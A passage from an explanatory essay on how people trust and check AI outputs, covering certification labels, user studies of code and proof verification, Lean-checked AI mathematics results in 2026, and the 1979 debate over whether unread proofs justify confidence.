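Labels have raised trust in some studies. Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, asked 302 Swiss adults how much they would trust an AI system in two imagined situations, one with high stakes, such as a medical diagnosis, and one with low stakes, such as choosing music. Participants rated the system again after learning that it had earned a certification label. On a scale from 0 to 100, average trust rose from 49.4 to 58.5 for high stakes and from 66.7 to 73.3 for low stakes.

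Some of that increase may come from the study's design, because everyone gave a second rating just after reading about the label, and no comparison group rated the system twice without a label. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally did not affect trust, although people trusted the system more if they trusted the institution behind the seal. Participants most wanted formal verification, even though they understood seals for it least.

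The label in the Swiss study covers security, data protection, reliability of the service and fair treatment. Some of the 12 people Scharowski and colleagues interviewed noticed that it did not cover accuracy, and warned that the label could lead to "blind trust". Their concern seems justified, because the label raised trust in high-stakes systems by nine points but gave no information about how often the outputs were right.

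*Certified But Imperfect*, a summary by the company OwnYourAI, describes a 2026 experiment with 644 people on the use of a certified system to identify bacterial infestations. Before using the system, people trusted it more than an uncertified one (3.53 against 3.19) and reported being slightly less vigilant. Afterward, their trust depended mainly on how well it had worked, and they were more disappointed when a certified system worked badly than when an uncertified one did.

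The summary also reports that certification led people to accept more of an unreliable system's correct advice. That is an improvement only if they did not also accept more of its wrong advice, and the summary gives no figure for that. A label on the whole system can't show which of its outputs are wrong, so there is little reason to expect it to help people tell correct advice from wrong advice.

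A label on each item could affect reliance more. In the university course that *Verified, not generated* (2026) describes, experts checked AI-generated study materials and labelled those they had verified. Students relied on the label instead of checking the materials themselves, and trusted it because they knew the person who had done the checking from tutorials. The paper warns that a label can stay in use after the checking becomes hurried. A Lean proof is less prone to this problem because a doubtful user can run the check again, but a badge that only reports a past check has to be taken on trust.

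### When people can run the check themselves

Programmers can test a model's code by running it, and some experiments have made this easier. In *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*, Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues (2023) gave 17 programmers two tasks, each with five programs written by AI. Eight programmers used an editor that continuously displayed the values a program computed at each line. The other nine had to run the programs and print the values themselves. There were six cases, all in the group without the display, in which a programmer accepted a wrong program or ran out of time before finishing the evaluation. With so few people, the difference could be due to chance.

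One task was to find the most common pair of letters in a text, choosing the alphabetically first pair if there was a tie. None of the five programs was correct. Three programmers without the display accepted one that handled ties wrongly. One of them had not run it, and the other two had tested only one program, on one input. One of those two had also relied on a comment in the code that the program resolved ties alphabetically. A comment is like a badge, since anyone can write one whether or not the code does what it describes.

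The display made checking easier, so programmers relied less on reading. On the other task, those with the display spent 14% of their time in the panel listing the suggestions, compared with 30% for those without it. *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024) describes another way to make checking easier. A model proposes a test, such as an input and its expected result, and the programmer decides whether the program should pass it. Programmers who used one version of this tool judged AI-generated code correctly significantly more often. According to the paper, they might not catch a test whose expected result was wrong.

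People seem to find it hard to check the formal conditions that a program must satisfy. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) asked programmers to compare such conditions with plain-language descriptions of what the code should do, and found that they did this poorly and were overconfident. Their judgement matters because a verifier can't make up for it. In a sample that *claimcheck* (2026) examined, every program with a defective specification still passed verification.

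People may also believe they have checked an output when they haven't. In *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program* (2025), most scientists were confident they could verify generated code, but records of their work showed several cases where they had not successfully done so. Some judged the code by the model's own explanation of it. *Can Large Language Models Help Students Prove Software Correctness?* (2025) studied students who used ChatGPT with Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Two trusted ChatGPT for the good reason that Dafny could check its suggestions. Another, who was tired and got code quickly, "strongly trusted" it.

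The study of 23 mathematics students in *LeanSide* comes closest to showing how people use a proof checker's verdict on single steps. The system restated each step of a student's proof and marked it green if Lean had verified it and grey if it had not. A fully green proof did not immediately reassure students who had doubts. One student, who had rated their confidence at 2 out of 5, was surprised to see the proof marked correct and became more confident only after comparing each restatement with what they had meant. That is the right way to use the marks, because Lean had checked the restatements and not the student's own words.

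But students did not always make this comparison. They usually turned to the grey steps first, and in three cases they failed to notice that the system had misread a step. The designers had tried to prevent such errors by making students click "this is what I meant" beside every step before submitting a proof, but most students left the clicking until the end. In 11 other rounds of revision, students did compare the two versions and found mistakes of their own that the system had silently corrected.

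When the researchers later showed students the Lean code, 20 of the 23 said that knowing the code existed was useful, but that reading it gave them no extra information they needed. The other three learned something from its comments. One found that a green step was true only because both sides of an equation were zero, which was not the reason the student had in mind.

These studies suggest that people check an output more when checking is easy and they can see the result. They also suggest that people check less when a badge marks the output as already checked, but there is little evidence for this, and no study has measured how often a badge leads people to accept a wrong output.

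### What mathematicians did with checked proofs in 2026

Mathematicians are better placed than most users to understand what a checked proof establishes, and AI produced several important ones in 2026. OpenAI published its solution of the Navier–Stokes problem on September 8 with a computer-checked proof. The dispute that followed was about credit, Live Science reported that month. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster said that OpenAI had taken up the method after hearing of unpublished work by Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denied seeing that work.

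Experts also had to read exactly what each theorem stated. OpenAI proved that a fluid's speed can become infinite under a smooth outside force. According to the mathematician Terence Tao, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof in November that this can happen without an outside force, and their proof also has a computer-checkable version. Lean can confirm both theorems, but only a reader can decide which one answers their question. The dispute over Connes's conjecture raised a similar issue.

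An OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in six papers dated December 4, 2026, and experts have barely begun to respond. The model constructed exotic four-dimensional spheres, which match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. Lean has checked the main result, as GeekRadar reported. Experts still have good reason to read the definitions, because an earlier formal version of the same conjecture lacked a basic condition.

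A computer-checked proof can be useful even when experts already accept the theorem. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, the structures mathematicians use to describe symmetry, and its human proof takes up about 15,000 pages. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026), Axiom Math reported that dozens of AI agents, directed by its staff, had produced a computer-checked version in 24 days. The work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. Mathematicians had relied on the theorem for decades, so the new proof probably changed few decisions about whether to use it. It was more useful to anyone who relied on one of the faulty arguments.

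Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened a proof found by an internal Anthropic model before publishing it in October. The proof concerns 3SUM, a problem they study, which is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. Computer scientists had long assumed that, for a list of n numbers, no method could take many fewer than n² steps. The model proved this assumption false, along with a similar one about shortest paths, and the published version solves 3SUM in about n^1.9992 steps.

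For a list of a million numbers, reducing the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 would save only about 1% of the steps, and the method's overheads would probably cancel out that saving. The result is valuable mainly because it shows that a supposed barrier can be overcome, and how. Confirmation that the proof is correct would have been enough to establish that the barrier can be overcome, but researchers who want to build on the method need an argument they can follow.

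Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal argued in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, published on September 11, that AI companies were harming mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but objected that solving a problem is only a proxy for the understanding mathematicians want. So a mathematician can rely fully on a checked theorem and still be dissatisfied with it.

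### Is a proof that nobody reads a reason for confidence?

Similar objections date from long before language models. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians become confident in a theorem as colleagues read the proof, explain it to others, simplify it and use the theorem in their own work, rather than just because someone has written a proof. This process tends to reveal mistakes.

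De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that formal proofs about programs are too long and tedious for people to check the way mathematicians check one another's proofs, so they can't earn the same confidence. They imagined a programmer whose verifier returns "VERIFIED". The programmer then knows that the program meets its formal specification, but not how dependable it is or what happens outside its intended limits. They also pointed out that the step from an informal requirement to a formal one must itself be informal.

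The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko raised a different problem the same year in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance*. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Their proof depended on a computer to check far more cases than a person could. Tymoczko argued that because nobody could survey the whole proof, mathematicians who accepted the theorem were relying partly on empirical evidence that the computer had worked properly. He compared this to a community of Martians who accept whatever a brilliant mathematician called Simon tells them, and write "Simon says" in place of a proof.

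Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist, replied to De Millo, Lipton and Perlis that a general election doesn't decide whether a theorem is correct. The philosopher Paul Teller answered Tymoczko in 1980 that surveying a proof is a way of checking it, not part of what makes it a proof, so finding another reliable way to check doesn't change the idea of proof. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker added that ordinary mathematics also depends on empirical trust, for instance that whoever did a long calculation made no mistakes.

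Proof assistants later strengthened these replies. In 2005, Georges Gonthier completed a proof of the four-colour theorem that a proof assistant checked in full, including the part that Appel and Haken had left to special programs. Nobody could survey this proof either, but instead of trusting those programs, users had to trust a small kernel that many other proofs had already tested.

Evidence from software also counts against the prediction that unread proofs would give no grounds for confidence. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) used random programs to test compilers, which translate code into machine instructions, and found more than 325 previously unknown bugs. One compiler, CompCert, had a machine-checked proof for most of its stages, and they found no translation errors in the proved part.

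De Millo, Lipton and Perlis correctly predicted in 1979 that almost nobody would read formal proofs, but such proofs can justify confidence anyway, which they denied. The social process they described is also less dependable than they suggested. Specialists announced in the early 1980s that the classification of finite simple groups was complete, but a major gap remained until 2004, and Axiom Math's agents still found errors in the proof in 2026. The theorem itself was correct, though, which supports a more modest version of the 1979 argument, that a widely used theorem is often more likely to be correct than its written proof.

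Their point about specifications has held up best. In 2026, mathematicians still had to decide whether a formal statement matched the problem by reading it and arguing about it. But they had far less text to examine, because a formal statement can be much shorter than its proof.

Tymoczko's comparison with Simon fits some users of a checked proof but not others. Simon's admirers can only take his word, whereas a mathematician can run Lean on her own computer, repeat the check with an independent program and read the theorem. The people who read that FinBot had a proof could do none of this, so they had little more to go on than Simon's admirers. They would have had a better reason to rely on the proof if someone independent of the bank had run the check and explained in plain language what it covered.

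The Fields medalists' complaint would stand even if every proof were certain to be valid, and neither side in 1979 fully anticipated it. How much it matters depends on what the user wants. A nurse who needs a correctly calculated dose loses little by not understanding why the program's arithmetic is right, but a mathematician who gets a true theorem without a readable argument is missing much of what she wanted.

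### When a missing proof counts against an output

Often the user gets an output but no proof. How much this should count against the output depends on how often right outputs do come with one. Let r be the share of right outputs that get a valid proof, and suppose that wrong outputs never get one. Then

odds that an output without a proof is right = (1 − r) × odds before looking for a proof.

With the programmer's model and a proof rate of 60%, r is 60/95, or about 63%. An unproved program then has an 87.5% chance of being correct, as found earlier.

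If right outputs never come with a proof, r is zero and a missing proof is no evidence. Diagnoses never come with a proof because they have no specification to check against. A doctor used to seeing a "verified" mark on dose calculations should not trust a diagnosis less for lacking one.

The value of r can also differ between tasks that look similar. For example, the programmer's model might prove nearly all of its simple programs correct but few of its complicated ones.

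| Programs | Chance of being right before looking for a proof | Right programs that get a proof | Chance of being right if there is no proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 99% | 95% | 83% |
| Complicated | 80% | 20% | 76% |

Her threshold for skipping a review was 97.6%, so she would accept a simple program without review before looking for a proof, but should review it if the search fails. She would already review a complicated program before the search, and a failed search hardly changes her estimate, so she should still review it. If she used one average value of r for both kinds of program, she would worry too little about the simple ones and too much about the complicated ones.

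The same reasoning explains why students in *LeanSide* were often right to ignore a failed check. The system could fail to verify a correct step because its library lacked a theorem from the course, or because a step that seemed obvious needed a difficult formal proof. Suppose it verified only half of the correct steps of a certain kind. After a failed check, a student who had been 99% sure of such a step should still be 98% sure, but one who had been 60% sure should drop to 43% and look for a mistake.

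One student said it was easier to be confident about a single step than about a whole proof, and so blamed the system for an error message on a clearly correct step. But students who didn't already know that a step was correct could misread the feedback. Some took a grey mark on a true but irrelevant textbook fact to mean that the fact was false. A failed search for a proof never shows that a statement is false, although a counterexample would.

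Retrying can help distinguish an unlucky search from a real problem. One student got a confusing error message, resubmitted the same unfinished proof, and got a useful hint. But if the library lacks a theorem the proof needs, further attempts will probably fail for the same reason.

The user also needs to know whether anyone looked for a proof. If a supplier always looks but mentions only its successes, a missing proof means that the search failed, but it means little if the supplier seldom looks. Most mathematicians don't write formal proofs, so a paper without one is not suspicious for that reason. Readers have more reason to wait before relying on a major result if it comes without a Lean proof from an AI company that normally publishes one.

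A clearer display could prevent some of these mistakes. Koomullil proposes an "assurance card" for each answer, with one of four verdicts: Certified, Partial, Residue or Abstain. A system that can't certify a whole answer would return the largest part it can certify and record the claims it dropped. This would stop a user from rejecting a whole answer because one claim lacked a certificate. But Koomullil tested the certificates, not how people read the card, and a user could mistake the remaining part for a complete answer. If the dropped claim warned about patients with weak kidneys, everything left on the card could be true and such a patient could still be harmed.
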